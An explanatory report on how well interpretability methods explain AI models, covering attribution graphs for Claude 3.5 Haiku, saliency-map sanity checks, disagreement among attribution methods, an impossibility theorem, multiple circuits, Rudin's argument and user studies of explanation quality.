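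The units are often not the ones a person would choose. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes with the word "during". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, they looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the researchers allowed more of them, which is called feature splitting. A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases a broad one would otherwise cover, so that the broad one represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Someone who sees a label such as "U.S. cities" would have no reason to expect those exceptions.

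The sum of features also leaves out part of the activation, and nobody can label that part. An active feature, like a word in the logit lens, shows that information is present but not that the model uses it.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph connects features from different layers to show how they led to an output. Feature interactions in the original network are too tangled to trace directly, so Ameisen and colleagues build a simplified copy, the replacement model, in which features take the place of the blocks of neurons. They obtain the features from a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces an activation from itself, it learns to predict what the neurons will output from what they receive, and a feature found at one layer can contribute to all the later ones. The quantity it minimises has the same two parts as before:

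Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖w‖ × a)

The first sum compares the predicted output ŷ of each layer's neurons with the real output y. In the second, a is a feature's strength, ‖w‖ is the size of its contributions to later layers, and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately strong one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features than to adding up their strengths.

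For a given prompt, the researchers then proceed as follows:

1. They run the original model and fix its attention, so that information moves between tokens exactly as it did in that run.
2. They replace the neurons with features and add "error nodes" that make up whatever the features fail to reproduce. The replacement now gives exactly the original output.
3. They draw arrows between features. An arrow's weight is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the connection between the two. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" is 0.6, the arrow has a weight of 1.2.
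4. They prune the graph, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes at a cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. They group features with related meanings by hand into "supernodes".
6. They suppress or swap some of these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features. For the Dallas prompt, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital. But the graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model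 seems to have reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time.

The method also turned up evidence that the model can plan rhymes in advance, which surprised the researchers. They had assumed that it improvised until it reached the end of the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

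These are selected successes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, put it at roughly 35 percent and attribute that number to the Anthropic papers, but it doesn't match Lindsey and colleagues' estimate. Lindsey and colleagues also chose the prompts and studied one model, so their estimate can't be read as the share of ordinary chatbot questions that someone could explain. Even where the method worked, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

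Some of the failures follow from the design. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the part a reader would most want explained.

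Error nodes hide other steps. In the largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features missed about 22 percent of the neurons' output by the researchers' measure. When the model refused a request for malicious code written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Inactive features are missing as well. The model seems to have "can't answer" features that are active by default and switch off when a name is familiar. To explain why it invents an answer about someone whose name it merely recognises, a researcher has to notice which of tens of millions of features are inactive.

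Another risk is that the replacement model reaches the right output by a different route from the original model. The tests in step 6 guard against this, but they are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and reported the result for whichever layer gave the largest effect. In their addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were now adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. These results support the general picture of two paths but not the precise account of how they work.

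Pafla and colleagues raise the more basic objection that researchers choose which features to group together and what to call them, so they may mistake their own concepts for discoveries about the model. This is a fair worry about the labels, but the Texas experiment partly answers it. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and labels before they measured the effects, and their prediction of "Sacramento" could have failed. The experiment does not show that the model has a single concept of Texas with the boundaries a person would draw. One of the features in that group is active on text about law and government in the state, which has little to do with finding its capital.

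A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and the researchers needed purpose-built software to explore it. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours. They also published simplified diagrams with a few boxes. Anyone can follow "Dallas → Texas → Austin", but the diagram doesn't show the error nodes, the fixed attention or the omitted features. A reader who doesn't know about these will think the diagram fully explains the model, when it describes only part of how a copy of the model works.

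### Language models as annotators

These graphs have become much easier to make since 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for generating them on popular models with public parameters. Labelling the graphs is still slow, and researchers have begun using language models to do it.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to annotate graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024. GPT-5 mini first described each feature from five texts in which it was active and from the words it promoted or suppressed. It then sorted the descriptions into groups, and finally merged or dropped groups. Annotating a graph this way cost about 5 to 60 cents, while a researcher can take up to two hours to annotate one.

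The program found a group for the intermediate step, such as the state, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The correct answer became more probable when the researchers amplified that group and less probable when they suppressed it. In another test, a language model was given a description of a group and ten features, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. It was right 81 percent of the time with automatic groupings and 67 percent with human groupings of similar size. Because a language model did the judging, this test shows that the groups make sense to a language model. It is weaker evidence that they would make sense to a person, and it provides no evidence about people without training.

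Patel and colleagues know that questions about capitals are easy. On arithmetic, their program's labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers had already found. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, had another model pick the 10 most promising, and found 2 of them interesting. In one of these, features for rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", before the model had mentioned any water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

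*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a harder task. The models had to hypothesize what each part of a circuit does, write code to test the hypothesis by intervening, and revise it if it failed. The researchers used 84 tiny transformers built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so they could check the explanations against the truth, which is rarely possible with ordinary networks.

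Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at choosing a component's role from a list of five, and was right 79 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at describing what the whole circuit does, and was right 83 percent of the time. The 79 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so always choosing that role would score 44 percent. The models did worse at describing individual components in writing, with a best score of 0.59, where 0.5 means partially correct and 1 means correct. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses, but then planned incomplete tests, wrote code that did not run, or left hypotheses unresolved. GPT-5.4 made the soundest plans, but only about half of its code ran without error.

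The task was also easier than real research, since the models received circuits that someone had already located, with an average of two components each. In a test on a natural network, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components involved when Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. These explanations are useful to a specialist who can check them, but a non-expert could not tell which two to discard.

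### How much researchers understand

Automatic labels matter more because experts also misread features. Addition is a rare case in which experts can check their labels. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and saw exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied only on example texts. For instance, they had taken one feature to respond to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to a 6 and a 9 in the last digits. They ask how much worse such errors must be for something like refusal, which may have dozens of shades of meaning and has no table of right answers.

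Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company's post about the 2025 papers, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Lindsey and colleagues call the complexity behind even simple answers their most consistent finding. Tools have improved since the post appeared in 2025, but the networks analyzed in the 2026 studies by Patel, Khan and their colleagues were much smaller than the models that did the annotating. Readers can infer little about how a leading 2026 model writes a legal opinion from a good explanation of how Gemma-2-2B finds a state capital.

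Researchers draw different conclusions from the gap. Lindsey and colleagues expect their method to lead to better ones that will replace it. Pafla and colleagues doubt that this line of work can ever supply everyday explanations, because even a partial account of a single answer takes special tools and intensive expert labour. Bryon Aragam, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, thinks that builders could make even the largest networks interpretable from the start, which would leave less to reconstruct afterwards. OpenAI's small network with few connections was an attempt at this, but it was far smaller than a commercial model.

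For the public, the most important limit may be that researchers who find no dangerous reasoning in a model could simply have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is a very significant chance of this with their present method, and that finding none should make people only slightly more confident that a model is safe. When researchers do find a hidden step in a graph and confirm it with an intervention, that finding can stand even though much of the network remains unexplained.

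## What proofs, technical tests and philosophical arguments show

Researchers can use proofs and computer tests, without recruiting participants, to find explanations that would fail for any reader. For example, even an expert could learn nothing about a network from a saliency map that would look the same whatever the network had learned.

### Scrambling the network

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using Inception v3, a version of Google's image network. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps for the same photographs after each step.

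When researchers scrambled the network, plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses one of the network's late layers to mark broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values while working back through the network, gave the same maps however much of the network they scrambled.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if its shape accounted for the answer. The maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a bird, and sees the bird's outline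 in the map, can easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method, averages the gradients found between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. After researchers scrambled the network's top layers, the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original, but the bird remained visible for several more steps of scrambling. This happens because of the multiplication. The score is zero wherever the photograph is as dark as the blank image, and elsewhere the photograph's contrasts show through even if the gradients are noise. A person looking at the two pictures may therefore miss a change that a statistical comparison detects.

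*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test results depend on the images. On new tasks with several objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. A method's 2018 result may therefore not hold on other tasks. The 2021 paper still agrees that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model to debug or explain it. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, and such a map can still be a poor account of how the network works.

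### When methods disagree

Two methods can both depend on the network and still give different answers, even for a single neuron. The neuron in the earlier loan example has output max(0, 0.5 × income − 1.2 × debt + 0.3). For the applicant with income 0.4 and debt 0.9, the gradient gives both features a score of 0.

Shapley values can instead compare her with a typical customer, whose income is 0.6, debt 0.2 and output 0.36. Changing the customer's debt to the applicant's lowers the output from 0.36 to 0 if debt changes first, and from 0.26 to 0 if income has already changed. The Shapley value for debt is the average of these two changes, −0.31, and income gets the remaining −0.05. The Shapley values therefore attribute most of the difference to debt, although the gradient gives debt no weight. Both are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change to her application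 and the Shapley values describe the effect of her differences from the customer.

Disagreement is common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed across different kinds of model and data. One of their measures is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common:

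agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k

If two explanations each list five features and share three, their agreement is 0.6. Other measures also require the shared features to be in the same order, or to have the same sign. The measures are based on interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanations disagree. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial.

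Another 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The models predate today's chatbots, but in 2026 Baer and colleagues still listed disagreement between methods among the problems users face. Some of this disagreement would disappear if each explanation came with the question it answers. That wouldn't help the loan applicant, because she receives only one explanation and can't know that another method would have ranked the reasons differently.

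### An impossibility theorem

The two loan models that gave an applicant identical SHAP charts are an example of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that different models can receive identical scores under any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a comparison group, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

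Suppose two models use only income. Between £45,000 and £55,000, the "rising" model's score climbs from 0.5 to 0.7, while the "falling" model's score drops from 0.7 to 0.5. An applicant with £50,000 gets 0.6 from either. If both models also give the bank's customers an average score of 0.4, completeness forces the same attribution in both cases, +0.2 for income, even though earning a little more would help her under the rising model and hurt her under the falling one.

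Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair always exists if the baseline includes cases outside the range the reader cares about and the type of model is flexible enough to behave in different ways outside that range. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. Given any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution score, one can then construct a model that has both by keeping its behaviour near her fixed and changing how it treats customers who are nothing like her.

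Suppose someone has a rule for reading attributions, such as "a positive score means that more income would help". Let a be the probability, in the worst case, that the rule correctly identifies a rising model, and b the same for a falling model. The theorem states that

a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves this, with a and b both 0.5, and so does always answering "rising", with a equal to 1 and b equal to 0. No rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee anything better unless the reader knows more about the model. The same limit applies to judging whether the output depends on a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival, an inference the theorem does not permit.

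To test whether the worst case occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions had indicated the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The networks were small, so the experiments are weaker evidence about current systems than the proof is.

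Despite the theorem, the scores still exactly divide the gap between this output and the average, which is what they are defined to do. For linear models, they also show how changing a feature would change the output. The gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. The theorem concerns features that can take many values, such as income, so it does not directly apply to a word that is either present in a prompt or absent.

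It also doesn't affect someone who can run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell, with over 90 percent reliability, whether a small change in any of 10 features makes a noticeable difference to the output, as long as the output cannot change too steeply. This favours counterfactual explanations, which report what happened when a program ran the model on an altered input. It also gives the bank an advantage over the applicant, since only the bank can run its model that many times.

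### Whether a circuit is the only one

Methods that look inside a model study its computation directly instead of inferring it from a summary of outputs. Some researchers use them to find a circuit, a set of the network's parts and connections that can do a task without the rest. They usually call it *the* circuit for that task, but several circuits may pass the same tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits within it that did this perfectly. They then tried to describe the neurons in each circuit as steps of logic. "Exclusive or" can be worked out as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the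 second without the first", which give the same answers through different steps. On average, more than 500 such descriptions fitted each circuit's activations.

The median number of such explanations rose with the network's width, from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. This is a reason to doubt that the figures apply to language models, which learn an enormous number of tasks.

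However, they do not disappear in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". The researchers searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both were right every time. After 20 searches, only 11 connections were common to all the circuits.

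Choosing the right name out of two is an easy test, which may partly explain why so many circuits pass it. With one of the search methods, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6 percent when the circuits only had to do the task, and 34 percent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues think the extra overlap comes from connections that are used for other words and have little to do with the task, but a circuit that reproduces more of the model's behaviour also describes the model more fully.

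Some connections matter more than others. Three alone were enough for 87 percent accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent. When Chen and colleagues split the task into two sentence patterns, however, they found good circuits without any of the three, so they reject the idea of an indispensable core.

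The choice of method strongly affects which circuit is found. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes a method whose circuit for the Mary-and-John task was as faithful as the others but contained none of the attention heads (the units that carry out attention) in the standard published circuit. Yet *CircuitKIT* also reports that, across several families of models, repeated runs of one search method from different random starting points produced circuits that overlapped by 80 to 92 percent. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is the only faithful one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with others of the same meaning can also change a circuit substantially.

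Researchers disagree on whether these differences are superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models, which are small open language models, continue a repeated sequence, and extracted 75 circuits for this task. Circuits found with rare words had different connections from those found with common words. But the connections specific to one group worked about as well for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99 percent of the performance. They also built small networks that used two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that the circuits were different selections from one computation.

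*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for analyses that differ in choices a competent researcher could defend. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 compared with 0.42, but what they did was practically uncorrelated. Both results may hold, because the other study mainly changed the words in a simple copying task, while this one changed the analysis. Until someone compares the two kinds of change on the same tasks, readers cannot assume that circuits with different diagrams do the same thing.

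How much this matters depends on the use. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a model may not mind which of many circuits she has, but the circuit may still be too imprecise for her purpose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components stayed much the same across examples of a task, but removing them damaged other tasks as much as the original one. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from example to example.

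Members of the public may mistake one possible explanation of a model's answer for the only one. When researchers swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which showed that those features could steer the answer. That finding holds even if other circuits exist, but their existence undermines the conclusion that the model originally reached "Austin" this way.

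### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

If explanations are this unreliable, it may be better not to need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). It runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model whose outputs should match those of the first.
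2. If they matched completely, the explanation could replace the black box.
3. So as long as people still need the black box, its explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
4. Readers cannot tell which inputs those are, so they cannot rely on the explanation, or on the black box because of it.
5. For most high-stakes decisions, builders can find an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
6. They should therefore use the interpretable model.

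The first premise is too narrow. It fits LIME, which builds a second model, but a counterfactual explanation is a single statement. "She would have got the loan with 2,000 less debt" can be exactly true, and a program can confirm it by running the model. A SHAP chart can also be accurate for one applicant without modelling anyone else's result. Rudin separately objects that such explanations may leave out too much to be useful. In her example, maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in a photograph of a husky look essentially the same.

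There is also a problem that the third premise does not capture. A second model can match the first everywhere and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in the United States use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A reader who was told "the model predicts this because you are black" would then have a false account of the calculation, however well it predicted the score. (The score could still harm black defendants unfairly, which is a different question from which inputs it uses.)

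The fifth premise rests on evidence, which is strongest for data in tables. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which has 130 or more inputs. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent, and the team gained far more by understanding a model's results and correcting the data. People affected by a short model can also check it more easily. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

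Nothing comparable exists for a chatbot. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that builders can make some vision networks interpretable without losing accuracy. Her examples from 2018 do not include systems that write text. Her conclusion is persuasive for the bank, which could probably score loans with a short list of rules, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a language model answered as it did.

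#### Science also simplifies

The philosopher Will Fleisher has replied that science also explains things with idealised models. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps people understand why pressure rises in a sealed container of gas when it gets hot. If a false model can provide understanding in physics, LIME's linear model is not worthless just because it is false somewhere.

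This is a good answer to the view that an explanation has to be true in every detail, but it is less effective against Rudin's fourth premise. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, for instance when a gas is close to turning into liquid, and they teach those limits along with the law. An explanation that is right for 90 percent of cases would be useful in the same way if it came with a description of the other 10 percent. LIME's bar chart has no such description, and the loan applicant could not work one out herself.

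#### People give reasons without knowing the brain

John Zerilli, also a philosopher, has replied that people understand one another through reasons without knowing anything about neurons. If a loan officer says "I refused because you owe too much", the applicant does not ask how the officer's brain produced the decision. On this view, demanding a full account of a machine's mechanism is a double standard.

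However, human reasons are a rather low standard. The imaginary loan officer described earlier sincerely but wrongly believed that the bank favoured long-standing customers. A person's reasons are useful partly because others can hold the person to them. If the officer refuses one applicant because of her debt and accepts another who differs only in owing more, the first applicant can object.

Pafla and colleagues illustrate what is missing with an imaginary clinic that must decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first it uses a points system: 1 for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for a raised level of a protein that indicates heart damage, 0.5 for being over 65, and minus 1 for a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least 2 points see the specialist that day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5, and anyone in the clinic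 can see that a positive blood test would have raised her score to 2.5 and changed the result.

Later the clinic uses a chatbot, which recommends the specialist and gives sensible reasons. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the blood test were different, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound like a colleague's, but they don't determine how the recommendation would change if particular facts changed. Zerilli's point therefore supports asking machines for reasons only if someone can check that the reasons constrain the output. The points system also shows that a model short enough to be its own explanation needs little further explanation.

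### What a short explanation leaves out

Developers cannot replace a chatbot with four lines of arithmetic, so any account of it short enough for a layperson to read will leave most of it out. Even a model that answers yes or no on the basis of 20 yes-or-no questions has to handle 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers. There are 2 to the power of about a million such models. A hundred words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form only about 2¹³²⁹ texts, most of them meaningless, so almost none of these models can have a complete hundred-word description of its own.

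The counting argument proves that no method can give a short description of every network. But trained models are not a random selection from the possible ones, so a large network may still have a short description. If it has in effect learned "refuse anyone who owes more than 7,000", those seven words describe it completely. Anyone who claims that a particular network is simple, however, has to show it.

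Leaving information out of an explanation is harmless if it couldn't change the answer to the reader's question. One true sentence about debt is enough for the applicant unless she asks about next year, because her income and job history may also have changed by then.

Claims that a model does not use a factor are the hardest to prove. One altered case can reveal that a model uses race, as with the law students' predicted grades, but no single explanation can show that it never does, because that is a claim about every input. A short explanation that does not mention race can easily give the impression that race played no part. Non-experts should be most careful here, since they might look for reassurance such as "it did not consider my ethnicity" in a letter from the bank.

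Someone also has to choose what to leave out, and that person may bring in their own concepts, as Pafla and colleagues warned about the labels on features. Two honest people could therefore simplify the same model differently.

Readers have to fill some of the gaps that an explanation leaves. A highlighted coffee cup does not show whether the network responded to the cup's shape, its colour or the foam on top, and a viewer will probably assume it was the feature she would have used herself. Baer and colleagues cite a formal analysis by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied GPT-2), which found that people's intuitions can affect what they understand from an explanation.

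People need some prior knowledge to spot a model's errors from an explanation. A program calculates an attribution from the model and the input, without the right answer, so the attribution cannot by itself show that the output is wrong. When LIME highlighted the snow behind a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, people could see the problem only because they already knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf. Someone without medical knowledge might notice nothing odd about an equally bad explanation of a blood test.

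No proof or test on a network can establish how readers fill the gaps in an explanation, because that is a fact about people. Baer and colleagues therefore varied the correctness of their explanations and then tested people.

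## Experiments on whether non-experts can predict the model

If an explanation teaches someone how a model works, that person should get better at predicting the model's next output. Baer and colleagues tested this in 2026 with explanations that were wrong by a known amount. Between 2020 and 2022, other teams ran related experiments on image networks and found that explanations helped some people on some tasks.

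### A test with explanations of known quality

Each of the 200 participants saw a series of jagged lines, all 200 points long. The researchers had made each line by adding a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to random ups and downs. The added feature covered 30 points and could be anywhere along the line. It was hard to find by eye because the random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so a heatmap laid over the line marked where it was.

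With a fully correct heatmap, participants could solve the task by looking at the highlighted stretch and answering A if the line peaked there or B if it dipped. They weren't told this rule and had to work it out during 20 practice rounds, before the 20 test lines. To make the explanations less correct, the researchers slid the heatmap sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the feature. Each participant saw only one level of correctness.

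All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 134 reported no technical background. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

With perfect explanations, people predicted almost 14 of the 20 lines correctly on average. At 70 percent correctness they predicted about 11, which is close to guessing. The gap is 14.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 22, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent correctness was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

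Accuracy hardly changed between the 70 and 55 percent levels, which Baer and colleagues take as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent. This is weak evidence, because people who are already close to guessing cannot get much worse. Four levels are also too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady decline that levels off near chance.

Individual results were more divided than the averages suggest. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. Guessing would achieve that about once in 170 attempts, so these participants had clearly learned something. Many of the other 28 stayed near chance. In the 70 and 55 percent groups, nobody predicted more than 15 lines correctly. Errors in the explanation therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the model, rather than lowering everyone's score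 slightly.

Fewer people could name the rule than could use it. Only 14 of the 51 people given perfect explanations wrote that the AI looked for peaks or valleys in one place. Others mentioned the overall trend of the line, how much it varied, or where the highlight was. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, writing for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They may not have realised that the heatmap marked something in the line underneath.

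People's sense of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy. In the group with perfect explanations, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55 percent group, 37 percent still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than guessing.

### What the experiment leaves open

Fewer than half the people given perfect explanations became good at predicting the simulated AI, even though the conditions were favourable. The AI never made a mistake and followed one simple rule, which real systems rarely do. Participants also practised with feedback, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check twice. However, the unlabelled lines they worked with were unfamiliar material. A nurse reading a heatmap on a heart tracing would know what the bumps mean, and might do better or might just see what she expected.

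Every group received some explanation, so there was no group without one for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether the displaced heatmaps in the 70 and 55 percent groups were merely useless or drew people's attention to the wrong place. The lack of a comparison matters little for the group with perfect heatmaps, because the researchers designed the lines so that people could hardly find the feature unaided.

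The experiment also tested only one format with one kind of error. Real feature attributions can scatter their scores or miss the same thing every time, which may confuse people differently than a highlight that is slightly off. Developers also don't usually report a score comparable to "85 percent correct" for a real method, because they have no known answer to measure against.

### Earlier experiments with images

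The image studies, by contrast, used real networks, but the researchers had less control over how good the explanations were and what people already knew.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether VGG16, an image network of the 2010s, would recognise a cat or a horse in a photograph. The participants had a technical background, though not necessarily in machine learning. For each of 14 photographs, they could study 12 similar ones and the network's outputs for them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 examples. Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those without, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045).

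Both figures are lower than the 71 percent that someone would have scored by ignoring every example and always predicting "yes". The network answered "yes" for 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly finding the animal in six and detecting one that was not there in four. Participants had no way of knowing these proportions, but they had plenty of examples of the network's mistakes, and they still expected it to be right in 67 percent of cases when it was right in 43 percent. They predicted 79 percent of its correct detections, 47 percent of its false alarms and 37 percent of its misses. Many of them seem to have decided whether there was a cat in the picture and assumed the network would agree, although Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not allow firm conclusions about the separate kinds of outcome.

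The maps changed which features participants thought the network used. Of the features named by people with maps, 84 percent were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline. Without maps the share was 55 percent, and people more often mentioned the background, the colours or the quality of the picture. The change is an improvement if the network relies on features that a map can highlight. But a saliency map cannot identify poor lighting or low contrast as the reason for a prediction, so it may also have drawn attention away from real causes of error. Alqaraawi's (2022) later thesis on four user studies, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, again concludes that saliency maps improve people's predictions only moderately.

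People can also learn about a network without an explanation method, by looking at its inputs and outputs. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared this approach with two more elaborate ones. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of one pair of legs. They skewed the training images so that Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks and, where the legs were ambiguous, to be red instead of blue. The network learned both correlations. Participants said which of five attributes were relevant to the network's output: the legs, the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks, its posture and the background. This tests whether people can identify the attributes a model uses, not whether they can predict its outputs.

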